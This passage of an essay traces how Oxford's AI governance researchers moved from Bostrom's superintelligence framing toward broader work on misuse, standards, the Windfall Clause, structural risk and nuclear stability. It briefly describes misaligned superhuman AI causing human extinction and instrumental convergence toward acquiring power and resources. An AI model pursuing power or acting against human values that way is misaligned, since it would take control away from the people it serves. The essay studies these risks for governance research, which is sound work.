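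Finally, there might be a great deal to share. The paper's example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for every human being, paid for with 5% of world output. For 7.6 billion people, this would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on how one adjusts for prices in different countries, or roughly six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

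In a world that rich, someone who cared only slightly about the poor would still pay for the scheme. The people in charge would therefore need only some generosity, however little. The authors call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. Their function f maps any positive concern for the poor to nearly full provision, and zero concern to zero.

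Much of this reasoning doesn't need superintelligence. The basic income requires enormous growth, whatever its source, and the insurance argument requires only high stakes and uncertainty about who will win. Weaker but still disruptive AI would support both to some degree. The method's neutrality is less convincing in the efficiency group, where stabilising the world might mean a single world authority or intensive global surveillance. The paper recommends such measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow, but a reader who fears world government more than most catastrophes will not agree that the same policy direction is desirable for everyone.

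Dafoe reused most of the list in his agenda and wrote that these desiderata "gain distinctive importance in a world of superintelligent AI". He left out the two about population and gave no reason. If he followed the joint paper's reasoning, he is unlikely to have dropped them for being too remote, because the paper warns that people may mistreat digital minds well before AI reaches the human level.

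### The agenda's scenario and its three clusters

The agenda also opens with the hypothetical case of a laboratory that expects superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe sets this case only a year in the future. Besides persuasion and cyber-operations, the strategic domains might include lie detection, the manipulation of social networks, military intelligence, bargaining, engineering, science and "potentially AI research itself". The laboratory knows that breakthroughs are likely but doesn't know which will come first, or whether several small ones might together transform the world.

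No machine in this scenario has to be better than people at everything, but if AI research is one of the domains, the laboratory could soon use its new tools to build one that is. The joint paper assumes the world is approaching superintelligence and discusses how to manage it. Dafoe begins a little earlier, when nobody yet knows what the laboratory will have, and defines the governance problem as preparing for that moment "along with all other high-stakes implications of advanced AI".

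Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a city. Research on the technical landscape, like a study of the price and strength of steel, covers what AI might be able to do, how quickly it might progress and what it would take to make it safe. AI politics covers the competing aims of companies, governments, researchers and the public, which correspond to those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance, like a master plan, describes what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe admits that this last cluster is the least developed.

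The clusters overlap. Under politics, for example, Dafoe sketches four kinds of institution that might offer a way out of an international race. The mildest is an agency that sets safety standards. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and a third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, like the Atomic Development Authority, an international body that American officials proposed for nuclear energy after the Second World War. A standards agency could suit fairly ordinary AI, but only a technology of great military importance would justify direct control.

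Dafoe also notes that research on domestic politics is generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence arrives within ten years. Research on trade and industrial policy matters most before AI gives countries a strategic military advantage, because security concerns would probably dominate after that. He covers several possible futures, and superintelligence is important in some of them.

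### Which catastrophes need superintelligence

Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk. The first, robust totalitarianism, could come from a collection of narrow tools, none of which has to reason well about anything outside its own task. Autonomous weapons, for instance, would let a dictator repress the population without the consent of soldiers, who have historically been a check on leaders.

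War between great powers, Dafoe's second source, could also happen without superintelligence. It might start through accidental escalation, or because a country attacked a rival before AI could give that rival an overwhelming advantage. He calls such dangers "systemic" because they can arise from the way countries compete, even when every machine works as intended. He says political dynamics could be catastrophic "short of human-level AI" if they led to great-power war or oppressive totalitarianism.

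The third source of risk does require something close to superintelligence. Developers might build "broadly superhuman AI systems" that are not fully aligned with human values, and humanity might die out or permanently lose much of what it values as a result. This is the central danger in Bostrom's 2014 book. Dafoe argues that the risk is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety measures take time and money.

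The last source is a slow loss of values through competition. Even if humanity escapes the other three, each actor may repeatedly have to choose between what it cares about and what keeps it rich or powerful. Dafoe doesn't say how capable the AI must be. Elsewhere in the agenda he describes a milder case, in which countries cut taxes and welfare to attract capital during decades without other forms of transformative AI. Competition can evidently erode values without superintelligence, then. Bostrom and colleagues give a more futuristic example, in which countries that protect digital workers from exploitation lose business to countries that don't.

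Only one of the four risks requires superintelligence, but superintelligence could make the others worse. Dafoe writes that superintelligence, "and advanced AI more generally", might produce extreme inequality, global tyranny or nuclear conflict, as well as machines that nobody controls.

### What the agenda kept from Bostrom

The agenda's first sentence makes a stronger claim than any in the joint paper's main text. Dafoe writes that AI "is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks within this century". This falls a little short of superintelligence, which he defines a few pages later as AI "vastly better than humans at all important tasks". But he presents as likely something close to what he and his co-authors only assume in the joint paper, even though that paper has "superintelligent" in its title.

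Superintelligence is less prominent. Dafoe introduces it after discussing economics and security, "from a more long-term and abstract perspective". But it returns in the chapter on safety, where he credits earlier thinking about human-level and superhuman AI with several important insights. These include the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent system could pursue any set of values, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire power and resources.

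In the same chapter, Dafoe sorts views about the difficulty of safety by cost. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, and on the medium view 10–100%. On the hard view, it costs more than the system itself, and making a superintelligence safe is like attempting a Moon landing with a rocket that has never been test-flown. Dafoe doesn't choose between these views, but he wants to know which is right because the answer affects how extreme the political remedies would have to be.

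For readers who want another overview of the field, he recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, especially the chapters on the intelligence explosion, decisive strategic advantage, worlds with several competing powers, and strategy. His only other recommendation is a collection of online resources from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Recommending those chapters to newcomers suggests that he had not abandoned Bostrom's picture.

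### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disagreed with Bostrom, his colleague at FHI, about what superintelligence would be. Between December 2016 and November 2018, he wrote a series of documents, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. FHI published them as a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), with a notice that the views were not necessarily the institute's.

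Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, meaning tasks that systems perform for clients. He called this "comprehensive AI services" and objected to treating advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he started from the premise that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. He argued that future systems will automate more human tasks. Because research and development is itself a bundle of such tasks, AI can gradually automate the making of AI. The technology then improves itself recursively, until there are services for nearly everything, including developing new services.

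This is Good's intelligence explosion, but the improvement happens across a whole industry instead of in a machine that rewrites itself. Each product can stay fixed once its developers have tested and released it. Self-driving cars illustrate why developers might prefer to work this way. A thousand cars that send their data to a central team gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car learning alone. The team can train a better version, test it and send it to every car. A car that modified itself on the road would learn more slowly and be harder to trust.

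Drexler thought the usual definition of superintelligence obscured this possibility by confusing the ability to learn with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but they call an expert intelligent because he already performs well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence, since a finished program can perform a task without learning anything more.

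Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler saw no benefit in giving it goals about the future of the world. He expected that developers could combine many such bounded services to get whatever a general agent might offer, with less danger.

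Drexler did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe. AI services could help criminals, disrupt employment, or please people while harming them. Somebody might still use them to build a dangerous agent, such as one that pursues money without limit, and several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also accepted that automated AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next, which could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. But he distinguished having enormous abilities from having an advantage over everyone else. If many actors already used superintelligent services for security, the world might be well defended against a hostile superintelligence that arrived later.

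The weakest part of Drexler's case is the claim that separate services would be the natural way to build broad abilities. He doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage. A single large language model can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation, and developers have turned such models into agents. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a blogger who had talked with Drexler repeatedly, had already described the ideas as important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions.

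Whether or not Drexler was wrong about language models, his report shows that researchers at FHI could take superintelligence seriously and still dispute Bostrom's account of it. They also read one another's work. Drexler thanked both Bostrom and Dafoe, the joint paper thanks Drexler, and Dafoe cited Drexler's unfinished documents in the agenda when he listed AI services as a possible alternative to general agents.

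### One case within a wider class

Superintelligence became one case within a wider class. Dafoe is clearest about this when he describes AI safety, whose "ultimate goals" are the safety and alignment of superintelligent systems. Its intermediate goals are to reduce accidents, misuse and other risks from advanced systems, and its near-term applications include safe self-driving cars. Bostrom and colleagues also start with the wider class. Under the heading "The prospect of radically transformative AI", they note the common belief that AI has "transformative potential", then turn to superintelligence as a more controversial and speculative prospect.

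The change is still substantial. The joint paper discusses policy questions because superintelligence would change their answers, while the agenda covers surveillance states and nuclear crises as problems that deserve study even if superintelligence never arrives. That gave Dafoe's team reasons to work on a much larger set of problems.

These researchers' choice of words is also an unreliable guide to what they believed. Drexler kept "superintelligence" in his title while arguing that the powerful, self-improving agent usually called by that name was unnecessary. Dafoe preferred "transformative AI" but still included the misaligned superhuman machine in his list of catastrophes.

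## What the group published on near-term policy

GovAI issued an annual report for each year from 2018 to 2020. It counted more than ten research outputs for 2018. For 2019, when its core team had grown from five researchers to seven, it listed one major report, nine academic publications, four opinion pieces and a doctoral thesis. For 2020, with nine researchers, it listed two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts.

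These totals overstate the growth. The 2019 list includes six papers for a February 2020 conference, five of which are also in the 2020 list. The chapter on superintelligence by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn is in both the 2018 and 2020 lists. Without such repeats, the 2020 list has about a dozen new reports and academic publications.

The publications cover subjects such as export controls, antitrust law, corporate patents, long-run economic growth and coronavirus contact-tracing apps. Of the main publications, only the chapter by Bostrom and his colleagues mentions superintelligence in its title, and none mentions transformative AI. Most titles use plain "AI". The group therefore used the new vocabulary mainly in texts that explained its purpose, such as the agenda, and rarely in its everyday policy work.

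According to Jade Leung, the group was not ready to recommend near-term policies in August 2018. In 2019 Peter Cihon led a joint submission to the US government, which had asked for advice on technical standards for AI. In 2020 the team sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI strategy. Members of the group also helped write a guide for researchers submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had begun to require a statement on each paper's effects on society. The guide received over 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 submissions to the conference.

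### Misuse, China and public opinion

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Miles Brundage as lead author, came out in February 2018, six months before the agenda. GovAI describes it as "incubated and largely prepared" at Oxford. Brundage and his co-authors surveyed how people might use AI to threaten security, and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate such attacks. They started from techniques that were already spreading through useful applications, such as machine translation and medical image analysis, so people responsible for security could begin work without believing that a breakthrough was coming. If AI did become much more powerful, misuse would become more dangerous and the same precautions would matter more.

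Toby Shevlane and Dafoe later examined one such precaution, limiting what researchers publish. In computer security, publishing a flaw in a program often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued against assuming the same of AI research. Laboratories could change their publication habits immediately, and those habits would still apply to the release of later, more capable systems.

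*Malicious Use* received coverage in more than 50 outlets, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Dafoe and his co-authors also attracted wide coverage with a survey that asked machine-learning researchers when AI would exceed human performance. By one measure, it was the sixteenth most discussed academic article of 2017. The press was evidently willing to report on the distant future too, so the coverage of *Malicious Use* is not strong evidence that the group turned to present-day problems to get attention.

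Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) concerned the AI industry of its day. Ding compared China's AI strategy with the country's earlier plans for science and technology, and related its policies to the inputs to AI development, such as hardware, data and talented scientists. He also built an index to measure any country's AI potential. Foreign officials deciding how to respond to China could use such findings immediately. In 2019, Ding and Helen Toner, who was also affiliated with GovAI, testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI.

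Ding discussed what China's AI ambitions mean for AI safety, national security and economic development. Dafoe's argument that racing countries neglect safety has the clearest connection to more powerful AI. Officials who overestimate a rival may start a race that neither country needs. Ding, Toner and Remco Zwetsloot warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 against treating AI as an arms race between America and China.

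Zhang and Dafoe's survey (2019) gave legislators evidence about public opinion. With the polling company YouGov, they asked 2,000 Americans about automation at work, international cooperation, the importance of various problems in AI governance, and which institutions they trusted to develop and regulate AI. Few scholars had studied such attitudes, so Zhang and Dafoe chose breadth over depth. In a separate report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Zhang wrote that an overwhelming majority of Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed but disagreed about how to regulate particular uses, such as facial recognition by the police, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons. Legislators could therefore learn little from the general agreement about which laws would be popular. The survey is indirectly relevant to more powerful AI, because public opinion limits what governments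 can do and later researchers can use a survey from 2018 or 2019 as a baseline.

### Standards and promises that outsiders can check

Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) dealt with technical standards, a slower and less visible kind of policy. These are specifications that companies agree to follow, often so that their products work together or meet a minimum level of safety. Two large standards bodies, ISO and IEEE, were already writing standards for AI, but Cihon feared that they would neglect important aims, including a culture of responsible deployment and the use of safety specifications in basic research. Leading laboratories shared those aims but were "conspicuously absent" from the process, so they could begin to address the problem immediately by taking part.

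The report's subtitle refers to "global coordination in AI research & development", which connects it to the group's larger concerns. A standards agency was the mildest of the agenda's four remedies for an international race. If experts from rival countries already meet to agree on modest standards, they can use those meetings to discuss stricter ones later, though they might not agree when military advantage is at stake.

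*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed steps that developers and others could take to make claims about AI easier to verify, especially claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Rivals and regulators have little reason to trust a promise to develop AI carefully if they cannot check it. Laboratories could apply these ideas to the systems they were already building. The same methods would matter in a race towards much more powerful AI, since each developer would need evidence that the others were not cutting corners. The paper was only partly an Oxford work. OpenAI researchers led it, and its 59 authors included three GovAI researchers and six GovAI affiliates.

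### The Windfall Clause

Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI company would make a legally binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with first proposing the idea. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested treating annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the world economy's yearly output, as a windfall. They found no company that had ever earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product, and among existing firms only the oil company Saudi Aramco exceeded 0.1%.

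O'Keefe and his co-authors considered two possible futures. AI might be a general purpose technology like electricity, and raise productivity over several decades while a few firms took much of the gain. More speculatively, it might replace human workers in most tasks and make the economy grow faster than ever. They thought a windfall unlikely but not implausible, and noted that AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI within three decades at more than 25%.

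The windfall clause proposal does not require superintelligence, but much of its reasoning comes from the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, which the report quotes on the turbulence of a "machine intelligence revolution". An earlier conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), also reused the chapter's argument that those who bear the risk should share the gains. Dafoe and Flynn helped write all three texts, so the proposal was partly an application of their work on superintelligence.

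The proposed schedule works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. Suppose that a company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Its profits are then almost 1.9% of world product, and it owes the following:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Profit in the slice | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
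| 0–0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate raises little money, but it gives the company and the recipients practice with smaller sums. Early payments would also make it harder for the company to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

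The result depends heavily on the size of the world economy. The $268 trillion figure comes from an OECD forecast that may not account for advanced AI. If world product were twice as large, the same $5 trillion would fall below the 1% threshold and the company would owe only about $45 billion. This is deliberate, because the clause is meant for firms that capture an extraordinary share of the world's income, however rich the world becomes. But $5 trillion would buy just as much in the larger economy, and people who had lost their jobs would still need help.

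Company directors have a duty to act in their firm's interest, so O'Keefe and his co-authors had to show that directors could lawfully sign away such sums. They concentrated on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated and where courts usually defer to directors' business decisions and allow reasonable donations. They argued that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, and compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been far too much pay for the head of so small a firm, but in 2005 nobody could count on the options becoming so valuable.

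The conference paper estimates the expected cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion. It assumes that the company would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever, and it discounts future payments by 10% a year. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at $64.9 billion if the windfall were certain, or about $649 million with a 1% chance. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in the same dollars. The published estimate appears too low, however, because at exactly 10%, payments starting around 2060 are worth roughly $100 billion in 2019. A 1% chance then has an expected cost of about $1 billion, or two and a half times Gilead's donations.

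The legal argument probably still holds after that correction, but it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. A company with a 10% chance of a windfall faces ten times the expected cost of one with a 1% chance, so directors can most easily justify signing while a windfall still looks remote. This makes the clause a good example of a near-term lever, meaning a policy, norm or institution that people could work on then and expected to matter later. O'Keefe and colleagues add that negotiations will go better in calm conditions, before some people have become very rich and others resentful.

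The obvious alternative to the clause is taxation, which would leave spending decisions to elected governments. O'Keefe and his co-authors conceded that taxes might be better overall, but argued that the clause needs only individual firms to agree, not political majorities, and could send money across borders. To reduce evasion, they suggested counting subsidiaries' profits as part of the parent firm's.

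A firm's reasons for signing the Windfall Clause are less clear. The proposed rewards are goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will impose heavy taxes or seize the company. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, found few cases in which private actors had restrained themselves in this way. The evidence from formal models is more favourable. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, proposed using the clause to promote safe development as well as to share wealth. They found that companies in their model rarely wanted to withdraw support, even after learning one another's capabilities. But the model leaves out the shareholders a real board would have to persuade, so the result is weak evidence of what a real board would do.

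According to GovAI, the proposal inspired the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, to start a Shared Prosperity Initiative. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way of distributing AI profits, since taxation alone may not be enough. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* is a related project to design an organisation that could hold such money on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest. In May 2025, the EA Forum entry still described the clause as a "proposed mechanism".

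### The dispute over near-term and long-term concerns

A company would sign the Windfall Clause now because of something that might happen decades later, so the clause is hard to classify as either near-term or long-term. Many people still sorted AI research under those two labels. Near-term work dealt with data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, and long-term work dealt with human-level or superhuman AI. The two sides were sometimes hostile to each other. Critics of long-term work called it a distraction from real problems, while some of its supporters thought the problems it addressed were far more important than any others.

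Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought people should divide over their reasons for developing AI rather than over near-term versus long-term AI.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that researchers on each side had reasons to read the other's work. Both worked at Cambridge, Stephen Cave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They told people with long-term concerns that present policies, research directions and collaborations could significantly affect later outcomes. Dafoe had made much the same case in Boston in 2017. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added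 that people with short-term concerns could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" and separated four questions that they combine: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, today's systems, which need large amounts of data, might permanently change what people expect of privacy, which would be a long-term effect of existing AI. Researchers who divide the field in two can easily miss such a case.

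The labels also caused misunderstandings. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had argued from survey data that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it did not threaten humanity. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being near. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

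They then charted research groups by the level of AI capability they studied and how far in the future the effects that concerned them lay. They placed GovAI among the groups concerned mostly with long-term effects, but spread it across capabilities from current systems to very advanced ones. Prunkl was a GovAI affiliate, so the judgment is well informed, although it rests mainly on the agenda. It also fits the publications well, since GovAI researchers studied the AI of their time in the reports on China, standards and misuse, and the group's reason for studying it could still be what might happen much later.

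Charlotte Stix, of Eindhoven University of Technology, and Matthijs Maas, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a more practical proposal in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Stix was also coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while they were writing. The paper borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who cannot settle a dispute over principles but face an urgent practical problem can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of its examples.

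Researchers with different concerns can support the same rule on publishing AI research. One may want caution because criminals could misuse a language model, and another because open publication of advanced AI could one day cause a catastrophe. Stix and Maas saw similar opportunities for agreement on military AI, disinformation, and laws against technology that lets authorities manipulate what people perceive and value.

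Stix and Maas also feared that quarrelling would weaken researchers' political influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Their example of failure was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler, later of FHI, and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. If AI researchers quarrelled in the same way, policymakers might treat them as competing interest groups instead of experts. Stix and Maas therefore argued for bridging partly as a way to gain influence, and said so openly, but they wanted researchers with different concerns to cooperate without hiding those concerns.

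The main objection is that bridging blurs priorities. In a commentary on *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, EA Forum contributor MichaelA (2020) doubted that biased algorithms or changing privacy norms would have long-term effects in the sense that mattered to him, which meant at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant only decades, he saw less reason to worry that researchers were neglecting the subject. People who come to see long-term risks as larger versions of present ones may also overlook problems with no present-day counterpart. For example, a basic income could help workers replaced by machines, but it would not address the risk from a superhuman machine with the wrong goals.

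Stix and Maas acknowledged several weaknesses of their proposal. An agreement that sets aside the parties' reasons for it may collapse when AI changes and those reasons begin to support different policies. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the parties agree only that developers should be "responsible", they have hidden their differences without changing anything. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to name specific measures, such as particular safety tests for certifying a product.

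Others proposed concentrating on the years between the near and long term. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggested the next 5 to 15 years, close enough for current trends to be informative and distant enough for people to change the outcome. These proposals did not end the dispute. In 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* accepted that long-term risks deserve attention, but objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive while existing models urgently need governance.

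### Private work and the skills of the staff

The group's publications do not cover all of its work. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel was examining the standard arguments that AI poses a grave risk, and GovAI mentions "a number of internal documents", many of which he shared with Open Philanthropy. These would be better evidence of what the group believed about superintelligence than a paper on export controls. Bostrom also took part in private events in 2018, including an "AGI Weekend" organised by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The published papers may therefore overstate the share of the group's effort that went into near-term policy, though the size of any overstatement can't be determined from the papers alone.

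What the group published also depended on its members' skills. The 2020 list includes papers by Dafoe and co-authors on women's suffrage and peace, on coercion, and on how states provoke one another. None of these is about AI, and they continue his earlier research on conflict. Ding wrote about China because he knew the country's AI policy, and O'Keefe's contributions were largely legal. Some of the group's new subjects may therefore be due to new staff rather than changed views about takeoff.

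## The 2020 argument for a broader research portfolio

By the middle of 2020 GovAI's researchers had written on many subjects, but they had not published a full account of how such different work would help. Dafoe published one on 17 September 2020, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote mainly for longtermists, and said that he differed from some of them in wanting to prepare for "more conventional scenarios" as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

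1. Superintelligence could destroy humanity or its prospects, but AI could also do so in other ways.
2. Several of those ways involve the effects of fairly ordinary technology on economies, armies and governments.
3. Nobody knows which dangers will matter most, so the field should work on several.
4. People will make the important decisions about AI later, in circumstances too uncertain for anyone to write the answers now.
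5. Research therefore helps mainly by producing people who are competent, trusted and ready to advise when the time comes.

### Three perspectives

Many longtermists came to AI governance from what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective. They worry about a superintelligent agent, and he thinks their perspective is most useful if takeoff is fast. From this perspective, the two main problems for governance researchers are keeping rival developers from cutting corners on safety and deciding how the successful developer should control its machine and share the benefits. Dafoe calls the second problem constitution design. In a footnote he quotes Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, which are 1 in 6 overall, 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

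The ecology perspective starts from a world full of different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together, or in combination with people, these systems might outperform humans at strategically important tasks even if none of them were a superintelligence. Dafoe cites Drexler's report on AI services and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. In Hanson's book, machine agents displace people from the economy and then compete until they earn barely enough to survive, without a superintelligence taking over at any particular moment.

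Most economists and policy analysts are closer to a third view, that AI is a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce workers' share of income, make repression easier, concentrate markets in fewer firms and upset the nuclear balance.

Dafoe writes that the superintelligence perspective identifies a sufficient condition for existential risk, but not a necessary one. If somebody builds a machine that could overpower humanity, everyone is in danger, however well governments handle other problems. But existential risk could also arise without such a machine. For example, the robust totalitarianism described in Dafoe's 2018 agenda needs only narrow tools, and it would be an existential catastrophe if it became worldwide and permanent. One plausible case is enough to show that superintelligence isn't necessary, but not that such cases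 are likely or deserve many researchers.

The perspectives are also compatible. If superintelligence arrives, its makers will be working within the laws, markets and international rivalries of the time. Someone who fears superintelligence most therefore has a reason to study how ordinary AI is already changing those conditions.

### Structural risk

Writers on AI commonly divided its risks into misuse, as when a political operative fakes a video, and accidents, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on the bad user or the faulty system. They wanted analysts to consider structural risk too, which is harm caused by the way a technology changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system.

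Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but even the possibility illustrates how a technology could contribute to a war while working as intended and without being misused.

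One can recognise a structural risk by imagining one person behaving differently. If a better-intentioned user or a more careful engineer would have removed most of the danger, the usual labels of "misuse" and "accident" are adequate. If someone else would soon have done the same thing, changing the incentives makes more sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

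Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

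AI risk does not divide neatly into misuse, accident and structural risk, because a single event can be both an accident and a result of bad incentives. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author recommend treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. One can then ask how much incentives contributed to the Uber crash, but not what percentage of AI risk is structural. The co-author later doubted in the comments that the categories were worth the trouble, since malice, incompetence and incentives often act together. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe also calls structural risk a "lens" to use alongside those of misuse and accident.

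### From better sensors to nuclear war

Nuclear instability is the first of Dafoe's examples of a path to existential catastrophe without superintelligence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had sketched the mechanism the year before:

1. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack gives its rival a strong reason not to launch one. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike.
2. To preserve it, countries hide or protect some of their missiles, submarines and command centres.
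3. AI that analyses satellite images and data from undersea sensors could help a rival find those forces and destroy them.
4. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons comes under pressure to escalate first, even if it wants only to defend itself.
5. The rival may foresee this and come under the same pressure.

Fear is enough to cause the later steps, even if the rival's sensors are not as good as people think. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no autonomous weapon was used and no program malfunctioned.

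Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. To find out, researchers would need to understand nuclear command, submarine detection, satellite imagery and cyber surveillance, which they would learn little about by studying only the most advanced AI laboratories. This is Dafoe's practical reason for wanting a wider range of experts.

It is less clear that a longtermist should give this path much attention. On the estimates Dafoe quotes from Ord, if AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, it would add 1 in 1,000 to the risk over the next century, a hundredth of the risk from unaligned AI. Dafoe answers that a danger can also matter indirectly. He uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and notes that policies against smoking can do more to prevent cancer deaths than spending on chemotherapy. A nuclear crisis, for instance,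 might leave governments too hostile to cooperate on AI safety. But his case for studying ordinary technology depends heavily on the size of such effects, which he doesn't estimate.

His other examples are shifts of power between states, inequality and authoritarian rule, the decay of reliable public information, and competition that erodes values. One reader of the essay objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay extra for a safe car. Dafoe replied that he meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, rather than for the customer. He argued that as a contest intensifies, some competitors drop out, and those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else. The reader accepted the conclusion for AI, but only because an unsafe system would harm people who had never bought it. Dafoe thought the problem could arise even without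 harm to outsiders, since people may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up.

### When a mixed portfolio is better

Dafoe argued that the right allocation of research depends on beliefs about the problem. People who expect a machine to soon improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive strategic advantage should concentrate on safety and on the groups most likely to build it. People who see the risk as spread over many scenarios should spread their research too, and work with social scientists and policymakers. Dafoe was very uncertain and saw value in all three perspectives, so he wanted "a broad and diverse portfolio". He hoped the field would be like a metropolis with dense connections to other disciplines, rather than an isolated island.

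Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a mixed portfolio, however. If each additional researcher is equally useful, a community does best in expectation by putting everyone on the most promising subject, even if it is unsure of its choice. When a mixture is better, the reason is usually diminishing returns.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a community has 100 researchers. It gives the superintelligence perspective a weight of 0.5, the general purpose technology perspective 0.3 and the ecology perspective 0.2. Each weight combines how likely the perspective is to be the one that matters, how much is at stake and how much research could help. Suppose also that the value of research on a subject is its weight multiplied by the square root of the number of people working on it, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. With *s*, *g* and *e* researchers on the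 three subjects, the total value is

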